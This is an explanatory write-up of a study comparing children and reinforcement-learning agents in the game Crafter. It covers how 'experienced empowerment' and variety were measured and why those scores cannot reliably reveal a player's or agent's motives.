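To estimate a player's empowerment, Lidayan and colleagues counted what had followed each action in each situation. They reduced a situation to what the player was facing and carrying and any recent improvement in the player's condition, and left out movements from place to place. They then calculated the channel capacity of a single action in each situation and added up the results. They assumed that an action the player had never tried could lead anywhere with equal probability, so untried actions contributed little. They call the total "experienced empowerment".

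People who unlocked more achievements had higher empowerment and visited a greater variety of situations. Information gain did not correlate with progress in the same way, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying many actions that have no effect. Variety rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that an artificial agent could start by seeking variety and put more weight on empowerment later.

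But the correlation between empowerment and progress partly reflects how they are measured. Crafter's achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can make, and experienced empowerment grows as the player discovers actions with reliable effects. A player who learns to make a pickaxe will tend to score higher on both, whatever their motive.

Small samples can also inflate the empowerment estimate. If a player tries two actions once each and gets different results by chance, the calculation treats both actions as perfectly reliable and gives at least 1 bit for that situation. Lidayan and colleagues caution that their results are sensitive to how they describe situations, and that they studied only a small number of people.

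We know what rewards the artificial agents received, so we can use them to test whether empowerment scores reveal motives. The agents rewarded for achievements reached higher empowerment than the children, although their reward function didn't include it. The agents rewarded for variety had the lowest variety of the three trained kinds, though their reward and the researchers' score measured variety using different descriptions of the game. An agent's score on a quantity therefore doesn't reliably show whether it was rewarded for that quantity, and empowerment scores alone can't identify a child's motives either.

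The children's speech during play suggests another explanation. Among the ten who talked enough to analyse, those who more often voiced a goal, such as wanting meat or stone, also unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The proportion of questions they asked had no such relation. Lidayan and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it can't show that stating a goal helped. But a child who learns to mine stone because they want stone will also increase their measured empowerment, without having wanted more options.
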